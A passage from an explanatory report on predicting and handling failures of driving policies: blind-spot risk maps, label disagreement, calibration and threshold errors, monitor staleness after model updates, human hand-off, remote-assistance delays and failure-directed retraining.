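When several people label each recording, developers can tell whether labels conflict because people disagree or because the policy can't observe a relevant difference. Suppose a recording of the van gets five 0s and a recording of the ambulance, which produces the same observation, gets five 1s. The people agree about each recording, so the conflict must come from something the policy can't observe. Now suppose people disagree about two recordings of the cyclist, splitting three to two on one and two to three on the other. The pooled labels are five 0s and five 1s in both cases, so developers can't tell the cases apart if they pool the labels before aggregating them. A better sensor might solve the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide how much room a cyclist should get.

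### Dropping ambiguous cases

Many datasets avoid the issue by leaving out cases that the labellers can't settle. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional, presents 20,000 20-second recordings of unusual driving situations. An AI model first describes what the car did and rates alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. One expert then checks these labels, and a second independently audits the result. They correct mistakes and exclude ambiguous cases they can't resolve.

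Before correction, the reviewers agreed with the AI model on 84.69% of the driving decisions and 76.11% of the ratings of alternatives. These figures don't measure how often the two experts disagreed with each other or how many cases they dropped. Nobody carried out the alternative actions, so there are no outcomes to settle the experts' disagreements about them.

Leaving out cases that experts can't agree on is sensible for teaching a model to reason about traffic, which is the purpose of *nuReasoning*, but it could remove the most useful evidence for finding blind spots. Experts may disagree because the recording doesn't show whether someone is behind a parked truck, and a policy with the same cameras would have the same difficulty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recordings contain a blind spot, and reviewers can't settle 40 of those and 200 of the others. Dropping all 240 would shrink the dataset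 by 2.4% but remove 40% of the recordings with blind spots.

A good reason to drop them anyway is that ambiguous labels can damage a model trained on them. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, using two image collections and one music collection, all labelled by crowds. One of their examples is a blurred landscape officially labelled "deer", for which people had chosen every available label.

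Their method trains a network on the crowd's labels and records how much difficulty it has with each one. For an item $x$ with label $y$, the score is

$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E}\big[\sigma_y^{(t)}(x)-\sigma_{[2]}^{(t)}(x)\big],$$

where $E$ is the number of passes through the data, $\sigma_y^{(t)}$ is the probability the network gives to that label on pass $t$, and $\sigma_{[2]}^{(t)}$ is the second-highest probability it gives to any label. They average the scores of all the labels for an item, giving more weight to people whose answers seem trustworthy, and discard the items with the lowest averages. Removing between 1% and 10% of the items made the final classifier more accurate on new data or better calibrated.

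Applied to driving labels, the same filter would tend to remove blind spots. A network trained on nine 0s and one 1 for the same observation can at best learn probabilities of about 90% and 10%. Each 0 then scores 0.8 and the single 1 scores 0, so the average is 0.72 if all the labels have equal weight. An observation with ten matching labels scores close to 1. An ambulance that appeared in half the encounters would lower the score to zero, and that observation would be among the first removed.

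People's guesses about a blurred photograph teach a classifier nothing useful, because the photograph has one true label that they can't make out. A risk map's classifier, however, should learn that the same observation can lead to different verdicts. Developers could therefore remove disputed cases from the policy's training data and keep them, with every individual label, for the risk map.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a milder form of the same filtering. They keep every observation but weight it by the algorithm's confidence in its estimated label, so an observation with a 50% chance of being a blind spot counts least in training the classifier.

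## Reading a risk map

Dawid-Skene covers only the observations that people have labelled, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier to extend its estimates to the rest. The resulting risk map gives any observation a score between 0 and 1, and scores above a threshold trigger warnings.

### Building the map

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts observations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fruit is in the right half of the screen, and the forest averages the trees' answers. The researchers build the map in five steps:

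1. Weight each labelled observation by Dawid-Skene's confidence in its estimated label.
2. Try random settings for the forest and keep those with the best average F1. Each setting gets three trials, in which the forest trains on two thirds of the data and predicts the remaining third.
3. Set aside 30% of the labelled observations.
4. In the other 70%, copy the blind spots until they are as numerous as the safe observations, then train the forest. Without this step, known as oversampling, the forest could be right nearly every time by treating everything as safe.
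5. Run the forest on the 30% and choose the threshold at which the share of flagged observations equals Dawid-Skene's estimate of the prior.

If the estimated prior is 5% and the researchers set aside 2,000 observations, they put the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The map then flags any observation that scores above it.

A risk map gives scores for observations, such as "big white vehicle 20 metres behind in the same lane", which can occur on any road. MIT CSAIL describes it as a type of "heat map", but it does not show streets or mark dangerous junctions in red. One junction can produce a high score at 8:00 and a low score a minute later. To colour in a street plan, a developer would have to record which observations the policy receives at each place and average their scores. The colours would then depend on the traffic during the recording, and the developer could measure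 how much by recording the same streets on another day.

### Certain blind spots that rarely cause errors

The map estimates the probability that an observation is a blind spot, but a passenger would probably rather know the chance that the policy's action is unacceptable this time. These probabilities can differ greatly. Once a supervisor has correctly taken the wheel for an ambulance, the observation "big white vehicle behind" is certain to be a blind spot. But if only one in 1,000 of those vehicles is an ambulance, the chance of an error in any one encounter is 0.1%.

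The two probabilities are related by

$$P(\text{error}\mid o)=P(B(o)=1)\times e(o),$$

where $e(o)$ is the share of encounters with observation $o$ that lead to an error if $o$ is a blind spot. The numbers below are invented.

| Observation | Chance that it is a blind spot | Errors if it is | Chance of an error this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big white vehicle behind | 100% | 1 in 1,000 encounters | 0.1% |
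| Temporary lane markings | 20% | 1 in 4 encounters | 5% |

An engineer choosing which sensor to add might start with the white vehicle, because that fault is certain, but a supervisor deciding when to pay attention should start with the lane markings, where an error is 50 times as likely.

The probe from Liang and colleagues estimates something closer to the last column, the chance that a failure follows within two seconds. A 30% score from their probe therefore can't be compared directly with a 30% score from a blind-spot map.

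Testers would check the two probabilities differently. For blind spots, they would collect many observations with scores near 30%, encounter each one repeatedly, and see whether about 30% of the observations are blind spots. For errors, they would collect encounters with scores near 30% and see whether the policy's action was unacceptable in about 30% of them. Checking for blind spots takes much longer, because a rare danger may take thousands of encounters to appear.

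### Scores that oversampling makes too high

Copying the blind spots until they make up half of the training data teaches the forest that half of all observations are blind spots, so its scores come out too high. If the true share is $\pi$, balancing the data multiplies the odds of a blind spot by $(1-\pi)/\pi$. With a share of 5%, the multiplier is 19. An observation with a 10% chance of being a blind spot has odds of 1 to 9, which become 19 to 9, or a score of about 68%. If the forest behaved like an ideal classifier, a developer could convert its score $q$ back to a probability with

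$$p=\frac{\pi q}{\pi q+(1-\pi)(1-q)}.$$

The conversion is only as good as the estimate of $\pi$.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) measured this effect in models that predict a patient's medical risk. Balancing the data made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the chance of the rare outcome, without improving ROC-AUC. Calibration was worse for rarer outcomes. A model that overestimates risk could lead doctors to refer a patient for specialised tumour surgery too quickly.

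*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports the same problem in tree ensembles, such as random forests. F1 stayed flat or rose slightly while the probabilities got worse, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the problem. Fitting a curve from scores to actual frequencies on separate data restored calibration to roughly its original level and kept the ranking. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for creating artificial examples of a rare class, cites simulations in which this repair didn't always work. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a measure of calibration.

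Ramakrishnan and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold, which doesn't rescale the scores. The inflation need not affect their warnings, because the map flags a fixed share of observations, those with the highest scores. It does matter if someone reads 68% as a probability or multiplies it by the cost of a crash. Liang and colleagues give extra weight to the rare dangerous frames when they train their probe, which should inflate its scores similarly.

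To detect the inflation, a developer can group separate, uncopied observations by score and compare each group's average score with its actual share of blind spots.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their maps by letting the policy play Catcher, with the simulated human choosing the move whenever the map flagged an observation. The table compares two maps for the same policy, one made from the flawless demonstrator's labels and the other from the labels of the demonstrator who picked at random among acceptable actions.

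| | Flawless demonstrator | Acceptable demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| F1, labelled observations | 0.134 | 0.628 |
| F1, unlabelled observations | 0.258 | 0.396 |
| Moves with help | 28.8% | 15.4% |
| Average reward | 44.9 | −9.7 |

The map from the acceptable demonstrator predicted blind spots better by every measure, yet the policy earned far less reward with it. Dawid-Skene underestimated the prior from these labels, so the researchers' rule set the threshold very high. The map ranked dangerous observations above safe ones but flagged too few of the dangerous ones. Collecting more labels made things worse, because the algorithm's confidence in its labels rose while its estimate of the prior stayed too low.

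With the flawless demonstrator, the algorithm classified many safe observations as blind spots, which raised the prior and lowered the threshold. The map was only slightly better than random at telling blind spots from safe observations, but the policy got help often enough to avoid most of the danger.

A map with a poor ranking can catch more blind spots than one with a perfect ranking if its estimated prior is high enough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 observations are blind spots. A map with a perfect ranking and an estimated prior of 5% flags 50 observations, all correctly, and misses 150 blind spots. A map with a random ranking and an estimated prior of 40% flags 400 observations and catches about 80 blind spots, but the other 320 or so warnings are unnecessary.

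When the researchers then gave both maps the true prior, the acceptable demonstrator's map led to much more reward than the flawless demonstrator's. The low reward in the table therefore came from the threshold, and the better ranking was useful once the threshold was right.

Nobody knows the true prior probability of a blind spot on a real road, so another experiment used a third of the labels on flawless demonstrations to estimate it and two thirds on acceptable ones to find the blind spots. The policy did much better than with acceptable demonstrations alone. However, the prior estimated from flawless demonstrations was too high, so some of the gain probably came from extra caution. On a task where flawless demonstrations led to an underestimate, the same method could do harm.

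The contrast was similar for a policy whose training was stopped early. It got help on 51% of moves and earned 53.9 with the flawless demonstrator's map, but got help on 9% and earned 17.7 with the acceptable demonstrator's map.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't reveal a threshold error of this kind. To find one, developers can draw a random sample of the observations the policy receives, have people judge the policy's action in each, and compare the share of blind spots with the estimated prior. One acceptable action doesn't prove that an observation is safe, so the sample gives a low estimate of the true share. Developers can still use it to detect the dangerous error, a threshold set too high. If 12 of 200 sampled observations are blind spots and the estimated prior is 1%, the threshold is almost certainly too high.

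### Low scores where nobody collected labels

A random forest returns a score for every observation, however far it is from any labelled one. Suppose every labelled observation from the right half of Catcher's screen is safe and has the paddle at least four columns from the fruit. A tree trained on these labels won't split those observations by whether the distance is less than four columns, because it never is. The tree therefore groups a paddle directly under the fruit with one four columns away and gives both a low score. A low score on the map can mean either that people checked similar observations and found them safe or that they never encountered any.

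In Flappy Bird, a policy did worse with a map that had this fault than with no help at all. With a lenient simulated human, a policy that never got help earned an average reward of −316, and one that always got help earned 12.7. With a map trained on reviewed demonstrations, the policy got help on 5% of moves and earned −373. The starting positions were marked as safe in the review, so the policy got no help there and flew up in front of copper pipes, where the map had no labels. With a map trained on corrections, the policy got help on 14% of moves and earned −125.

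Corrections leave a smaller gap of the same kind, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill by carrying each "unacceptable" label forward:

1. From the recorded corrections, estimate how likely each observation is to follow a given observation and action.
2. Starting from each observation where the supervisor stepped in, predict which observations would have come next without the intervention.
3. Give the next few predicted observations an "unacceptable" label too.

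They also suggest a variant in which the label carries further but weakens with each step.

On the city street, ambulances never came closer than 50 metres during data collection, but delivery vans did. The recordings therefore contain what the model needs to predict a big white vehicle at 40, 30 and 20 metres. Those observations previously had only labels of 0, from the vans, and now they also get labels of 1.

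In Catcher, the repaired map earned about as much reward as one trained on runs in which nobody steered the policy away from danger. In Flappy Bird, the reward moved closer to what the policy earned with constant help. Demonstrations combined with corrections that had carried-forward labels also did considerably better in Catcher than demonstrations alone.

Carrying labels forward to predicted observations adds false alarms, because some of those observations are safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept this as long as it happens rarely, since the policy only becomes a little more cautious, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. A rough calculation suggests the rate could matter. If each predicted step is right 90% of the time, the third step is right only 73% of the time. Carrying 100 labels forward three steps would then put about 56 of the 300 new labels on the wrong observation, and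 some of those observations would be safe. If the aggregation step still treats a single 1 as proof of a blind spot, these false alarms would remain no matter how many 0s follow. A detailed traffic scene is also much harder to predict than a falling fruit, and the researchers suggest predicting a simplified version of the scene.

A developer can check in two ways for low scores that aren't supported by data. One is to count the labelled observations close to each point on the map and show "no data" where there are too few. The other is to delete all the labels from one region known to be dangerous and retrain the map. If the scores in that region drop to nearly zero, low scores in other unlabelled regions can't be trusted either. People can also review a random sample of the carried-forward labels to estimate how many are wrong.

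### How many alarms are right

Even with a sensible threshold, most alarms can be false, because danger is much rarer in ordinary driving than in most test sets. As an illustration, take a predictor with a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the figures for Liang and colleagues' probe on DriveTransformer. If $d$ is the share of moments that are dangerous, the share of alarms that are right is

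$$\frac{0.30\,d}{0.30\,d+0.05\,(1-d)}.$$

The table applies this to a million moments of driving.

| Dangerous moments | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 15,000 | 47,500 | 24% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 30 | 49,995 | About 1 in 1,700 |

At 20 moments a second, a million moments is about 14 hours of driving. If the false alarms come in one-second runs, there would be about 2,500 separate false alarms, or three a minute. In the bottom row, for one alarm in ten to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.027%.

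Another problem with a blind-spot map is that its prior is a share of observations rather than of driving time. A map that flags 5% of observations could give a warning 1% or 40% of the time, depending on how often those observations occur. For example, "big white vehicle behind" may be one observation among thousands on the map, but it can last most of a trip.

A developer could find both problems by running the map on ordinary trips, not ones selected for difficulty, and counting alarms per hour. This requires no labels and can be done before any passenger depends on the warnings.

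### Thresholds in a new town

A threshold that works in one town can fail in another because the scores shift. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (*WZPlanner*, 2026) trained a network on two CARLA towns to draw lane boundaries, the edges of roadworks and a path for the car, then tested it in four other towns. The network is a detector rather than a risk map, but it also outputs only what scores above a threshold. The camera version's F1 on the edges of roadworks fell from 0.72 in the familiar towns to 0.17 in the new ones.

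In one of the new towns, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.36. The network drew the same curves at both thresholds. It had already found many of the edges but had scored them below the old threshold. An F1 of 0.36 is still half the figure for the familiar towns, so the threshold explains only part of the loss. Sahu and colleagues could compare thresholds because they had labels for the new town, which a car arriving there for the first time wouldn't have.

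Thresholds don't always fail like this, and those of Liang and colleagues' probes held up fairly well on new routes.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether findings about six driving policies carry over from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They edited real camera images to remove a pedestrian or make the scene look like night, and measured how much each planned path changed. The ranking of the policies carried over for how far they planned to drive and for how steady their plans were when a pedestrian who required no reaction was removed. The measured values didn't carry over, and neither did the finding about whether seeing a pedestrian made the plan safer. These tests concern policies rather than risk maps, but they give some reason to expect a map's ranking to carry over to a new city better than its threshold.

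The easiest check in a new town is to compare the share of observations flagged there with the share flagged in the old one. A sudden drop could mean that the roads are safer or that the scores have shifted, and only new labels can show which. Some of those labels should come from observations just below the threshold, where a shift would hide the most blind spots. The number of labels needed depends on the question. Yang and colleagues needed at most 14 images to determine the effect of lighting and at most 51 to determine how far a policy plans to drive, but they needed hundreds to judge the policy's sensitivity to danger.

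### Maps that go out of date

A blind spot depends on the policy's action, so a map describes only the policy whose actions people labelled. Suppose an update makes the car pull over for every big white vehicle, so that it now errs with vans instead of ambulances. The old map still flags big white vehicles, but because of the earlier error with ambulances. A supervisor who knows about that error may see no need to step in when the vehicle is a van.

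*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) shows that a policy's failure rate is a poor guide to where it fails. It tested several driving policies in deliberately difficult simulated traffic. Two had the same collision rate, 51.43%, but their collisions followed quite different patterns. A third collided in only 25.71% of tests, but its collisions were much more violent, with an average impact speed of about 71 km/h. An unchanged overall failure rate after a policy update is therefore weak evidence that the old map still applies.

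Some labels remain usable after a policy update. A correction applies to one action in one situation, so it stays valid if the new policy takes the same action there. Demonstrations remain usable even when the action changes, because they record what the person did, which a developer can compare with the new policy's action. The developer can run the new policy on all the saved observations, discard the corrections where its action has changed, compare its actions with the demonstrations again, and retrain the map. If the update adds a sensor, the old recordings may not contain what that sensor would have measured.

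Monitors that read a policy's internal state can go out of date even if its behaviour hardly changes, because the same information may move to a different pattern of numbers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this in language models. Storing a model's weights less precisely reduced a monitor's ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests, while further training did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. In a follow-up test, realigning the internal numbers without new labels repaired all 111 monitors that needed it. The percentages may differ for driving policies, but Duan's recommendation to retest a monitor after any further training is just as sensible for them.

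Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found a similar decline on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. A monitor's average ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 on its original task to 0.536, close to chance, on another. The policy's weights changed along with the task, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Moving the threshold wouldn't have raised the ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

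Jadhav and colleagues instead adjusted the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded. After the switch, this raised ROC-AUC to 0.656. It made no difference in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the frozen one. On the original task, updating made the monitor slightly worse. Robot arms fail often enough to provide useful examples within a few dozen runs, but a car that fails once in several thousand trips would provide almost none, so its map would be out of date for much longer.

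A monitor can stay useful when the policy changes. *ReAP* (2026) trained a monitor on one robot policy and applied it to another without retraining, and the monitor still gave useful warnings. It takes the planned actions as input and doesn't read the policy's internal state, which probably helps. A blind-spot map could also use actions by scoring each combination of observation and action. After a policy update, it would score the new action, but it would still need labels for similar actions in similar situations.

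Developers can detect an outdated map by keeping a fixed set of labelled situations and repeating the test after every policy update. The quickest check is to measure the share of observations for which the new policy chooses a different action. People need to judge those new actions before developers can recalculate the map's recall and false-positive rate.

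## Using a prediction to ask for help, hand over control or retrain

If a risk map or failure predictor indicates a high risk while the car is driving, the car can ask a person for help or hand over control. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden it is, how often the person is right and how soon the answer arrives. Developers can later use the same predictions to decide which situations need new training data.

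### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's action is unacceptable this time, $C_{error}$ the cost of that error and $C_{ask}$ the cost of a question. If the policy carries on alone, the expected cost is $p\,C_{error}$. If it asks, and the person always answers correctly and in time, the cost is $C_{ask}$. The policy should therefore ask when

$$p\,C_{error}>C_{ask},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_{ask}}{C_{error}}.$$

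If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the policy should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. The table applies this rule to 10,000 encounters with each of three observations. The chances are invented, and the harm of asking one question counts as 1 unit.

| Observation | Chance of an error | Cost of never asking | Cost of always asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
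| Temporary lane markings | 1 in 20 | 500,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Big white vehicle behind | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Cyclist ahead | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | No |

Asking about the white vehicle halves the expected loss, even though 499 of every 500 questions are unnecessary. A policy that asked only when an error was more likely than not would never ask about any of the three.

The rule requires the chance of an error in this encounter, which a blind-spot map's score does not measure. Small mistakes in estimating that chance do little harm. If a predictor puts the white vehicle at 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the policy stops asking for help and loses the equivalent of one question per encounter. If it stopped asking about the lane markings, it would lose the equivalent of 49.

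If the person also makes mistakes, with probability $h$, and those mistakes are as serious as the policy's, asking is worthwhile only when $p-h>C_{ask}/C_{error}$. With $h$ at 0.5%, the policy should no longer ask about the white vehicle, because the person is more likely than the policy to get it wrong.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave this kind of calculation to future work. They give an unnecessary question the same weight as a missed blind spot in their maps, and suggest moving the threshold where errors are more harmful.

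### Asking for help in Flappy Bird

Their Flappy Bird test shows what selective asking can achieve without a cost rule. As in Catcher, a simulated human chooses the move whenever the map flags an observation. The bird earns 10 points for getting past a pipe and 0.1 for flying at the right height, which is high for steel pipes and low for copper ones. It loses 10 points for crashing and 100 for flying high near a copper pipe. The policy flies high as it approaches either kind.

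| When the policy asks | Reward, strict human | Moves with help | Reward, lenient human | Moves with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Map from unreviewed demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Map from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With the lenient human, using the map from corrections to decide when to ask recovers 58% of the gap between never and always asking, with questions on only one move in seven. Which of the three is best depends on how many points are deducted per question. In a 100-move game, always asking would score 138 more points than the map before deductions but use 86 more questions, so it is best if the deduction is less than about 1.6 points. The map is best from there up to about 13.6 points, and never asking is best above that.

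When the human is lenient, the map from reviewed demonstrations is never worth using, because the human marks the starting positions as safe and the policy gets no help before it climbs. Without the review, the mismatch at the start counts as a possible blind spot, so the human keeps the bird low from the beginning. The same happens when a strict reviewer rejects the climb.

That explains why the map failed to help, but not why the policy did worse than it did with no help. A little help may have kept the bird from crashing, so that it flew on and collected more penalties. The difference could also be noise, since the published table gives no error ranges.

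In Catcher, with the lenient human, unreviewed demonstrations led to more reward than corrections, but also to more questions. With demonstrations, the policy asked for help early, while the paddle was still far from a bad fruit, and the human moved it further away. The map learned from corrections had few labels for games that began close to a bad fruit.

### When the human has blind spots too

The human in those tests always knew the best move. The 2019 hand-off method from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which they tested with the red trees, does not assume this. In one example, the policy has never encountered ambulances, and the human is uncomfortable near trucks, so mostly gives demonstrations on roads without trucks.

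The method first looks for features that people use and the policy ignores. It fits a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, to predict the human's actions, and keeps the features whose weight isn't zero. It then tests each remaining feature that the policy doesn't already use, and removes it if the predictions are just as accurate without it. For example, if the policy already measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, a camera-based car detector adds no useful information and is removed. The ambulance features should remain, because the regression can't predict the human's lane changes near ambulances without them.

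Next, the method labels both parties' likely errors by comparing the parties with each other, because nobody knows the best action in the real world.

| Source of the state | Comparison | Label for the policy | Label for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Human's predicted action about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | Human's predicted action much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstration | Same action | Safe | Safe |
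| Demonstration | Different actions, ignored feature present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstration | Different actions, no ignored feature present | Safe | Blind spot |

In the simulator, the policy's own action values show how much worse the human's action would be. The last row counts the disagreement as a slip by the human. Someone who slips in 20% of moves has no particular blind spot, but the policy should still drive when neither it nor the human has a blind spot. These labels push the models toward letting the policy drive in those cases.

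The method could also go badly wrong in the case in the last row. If the car has no ambulance features, and no other feature such as size stands in for them, the method records a human error every time the human correctly pulls over for an ambulance. It would then learn not to give the human control, even though only the human can recognise the ambulance.

The third step estimates how common each kind of blind spot is. There is far more simulated driving than demonstrated driving, so simply pooling the labels would make human blind spots look much too common. Let $u$ be the share of simulator states labelled as human blind spots and $v$ the share of demonstration states labelled as policy blind spots. The method assumes that

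$$u=\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n},\qquad v=\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n},\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1,$$

where $\alpha_a$, $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_n$ are the real-world shares of policy blind spots, human blind spots and states that either can handle. If $u$ is 20% and $v$ is 10%, the solution is 8% policy blind spots, 18% human blind spots and 73% neither (the figures are rounded). These estimates are only as good as the mix of situations in the two data sets. Demonstrations recorded near a hospital would make ambulances look common everywhere.

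Finally, the researchers resample the labelled states to match those shares and train two random forests, one to predict the policy's blind spots and one to predict the human's. At every step, the policy drives if its predicted risk is no higher than the human's, and otherwise the human drives. This is the same as the rule for asking a fallible person when there is no penalty for asking.

### The highway with ambulances and trucks

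On the simulated highway, the car must avoid other vehicles by changing lanes or staying in its own. Ramakrishnan and colleagues varied the share of situations that were blind spots for the policy, and compared their method with the policy alone, the human alone and an "optimal" hand-off. The "optimal" hand-off learned when to switch by trial and error in the test world, which would be unsafe on a real road.

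The learned hand-off earned nearly as much reward as the optimal one across the range, and clearly more than either party alone. It left the policy in control more often than the optimal hand-off did. Reward fell in every case as ambulances became more common, because neither party had a safe action left when the scene was crowded enough.

The researchers then made the human act at random some of the time. The learned hand-off now outperformed the optimal one, but only because the optimal one had learned from a human who never acted at random. The learned hand-off had labels from the random actions and relied on the human less.

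These results come from an easy case, in which the car could already sense ambulances and a program with one well-defined weakness played the human.

### When neither party can be trusted

The three shares in the equations add up to 1, so they exclude situations where both the policy and the human have a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they don't handle this case. An ambulance next to a truck would be an example, and it would also be missing from the training data, because the simulator has no ambulances and the human demonstrates mostly away from trucks.

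Suppose the models give the policy a 70% risk and the human a 60% risk. The rule hands control to the human because the human's risk is lower, but its output doesn't indicate that both risks are very high. A third option, such as slowing down or stopping, would help. The car should take it when the lower of the two risks, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the expected loss from stopping.

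Something like a joint failure of car and remote assistant has already happened on the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's system can reject such advice but didn't in this case, and its agreement with the assistant was no evidence that either was right.

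### How long help takes to arrive

In the experiments, the human takes over at once. In practice, a person in the driver's seat first has to look up and understand the scene, and a person in a remote centre also has to wait for the video. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), Motional, Tesla, Waymo and others described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Markey. The table combines these letters with the delays his office collected.

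| Company | What remote staff can do | Average delay, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give advice | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |

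The delays include only the time the signal takes to travel. The average wait for advice, including the time a person needs to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. Current failure predictors give about one second of warning.

That second leaves a person almost no time to react. A car at 50 km/h is 13.9 metres from a stationary obstacle one second before hitting it, and it needs 13.8 metres to stop with firm braking on a dry road (7 m/s²).

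| Delay before braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | Stops just short |
| 0.25 seconds | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 35 km/h |
| 1 second | 50 km/h |

At 250 milliseconds each way, a signal to a remote assistant and back takes half a second, not counting the time the assistant needs to decide. A one-second warning is therefore useful for triggering the car's own brakes, as Xiong and colleagues did with their monitor, but not for calling a person. The seven-second warnings in the BMW study might suit a driver who is already in the car, but they would leave a remote assistant little time.

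The companies don't rely on people to handle emergencies. Waymo states that its cars' requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions, and that a car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question itself before an answer comes. Motional's cars typically ask when they are stationary or moving very slowly. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can take direct control only at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

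The cost rule can take this delay into account. If $C_{late}$ is the harm that still occurs when help comes late, asking pays when

$$p\,(C_{error}-C_{late})>C_{ask}.$$

If an obstacle is one second ahead, help would arrive too late to prevent any harm, so the car shouldn't ask for it. If the car is blocking an ambulance, help that arrives after ten seconds can still prevent most of a one-minute delay. Suppose a full minute's delay does as much harm as asking 1,000 questions, and harm grows in proportion to the delay. The probability of failure that justifies asking then rises only from 0.1% with immediate help to 0.12% with help after ten seconds. Blind-spot maps are therefore much better suited to problems like the ambulance. The car still needs something sensible to do while it waits, because stopping in the ambulance's path to ask for help would itself delay the ambulance.

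### When every car asks at once

Frequent requests for help can also overwhelm the people who answer them. Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February. Assuming each request took 30 seconds, they could handle 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. A predictor that raised three false alarms a minute, like the one in the earlier example, would generate 180 requests per vehicle each hour.

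The average rate of help requests hides surges in demand. In *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, Thubron describes the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when a spike in requests overwhelmed Waymo's assistance system and cars stood motionless at intersections. Cars with the same policy have the same weaknesses, so one unusual event can make all of them request help at once. If the threshold for requesting help were fixed, assistants would then receive more requests than they could answer. A better system would raise the threshold as the queue grew, reserving assistants for the cars where a delay would do the most harm.

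All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars receive help, so it is unknown how close they are to that limit in normal operation.

### Directing new training data at failures

Questions can also become training data. In its letter, Motional describes training the system on paths that its staff have reviewed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. But these are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total went down.

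Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automate the step from failure to new data. Their system works on collisions it has already found, but developers could give it situations that a predictor flags instead. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the policy on recorded scenes and collect those in which its planned path would hit something.
2. Have GPT-4o examine the camera images with the plan drawn on them, attribute the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather, and describe the kind of data that would help.
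3. Find training scenes that match the description, and take their captions and layouts (the positions of vehicles and road markings).
4. Generate new six-camera videos from those captions and layouts with a video model called DriveSora.
5. Train the policy further on the old and new data together.

On the nuScenes recordings, three rounds cut the average collision rate of the UniAD policy's plans from 0.31% to 0.19%. Finding similar existing scenes, without generating new ones, lowered it to 0.28%. Failure analysis and video generation both seem to matter, since the rate was 0.29% with analysis alone and 0.31% with generation alone. For a second policy, VAD, the rate fell much less, from 0.22% to 0.20%.

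Two of the headline figures from Ma and colleagues have weak support. They report that the system corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, but their count of failed scenes fell from 22 to 14, a drop of 36%. Of the 16 failures left after the second round, 10 remained after the third, so 62.5% is the share that the third round did not correct. They also report a 27% lower collision rate on a much larger private data set, but their results table gives no collision rates for it. The average distance from the recorded path did fall by 27%, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres.

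The count of failed scenes is still useful because it separates old failures from new ones. The policy had handled four of the final 14 failed scenes after the previous round. Anyone who retrains on predicted failures should therefore retest situations that used to be safe, as well as those the new data was meant to fix.

The test used recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car being driven. On NAVSIM, another benchmark, the method raised a different policy's score from 83.8 to 84.7 out of 100. Together, the results suggest that collecting new data aimed at known failures helps more than spending the same effort on data collected at random.

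### When retraining cannot remove the error

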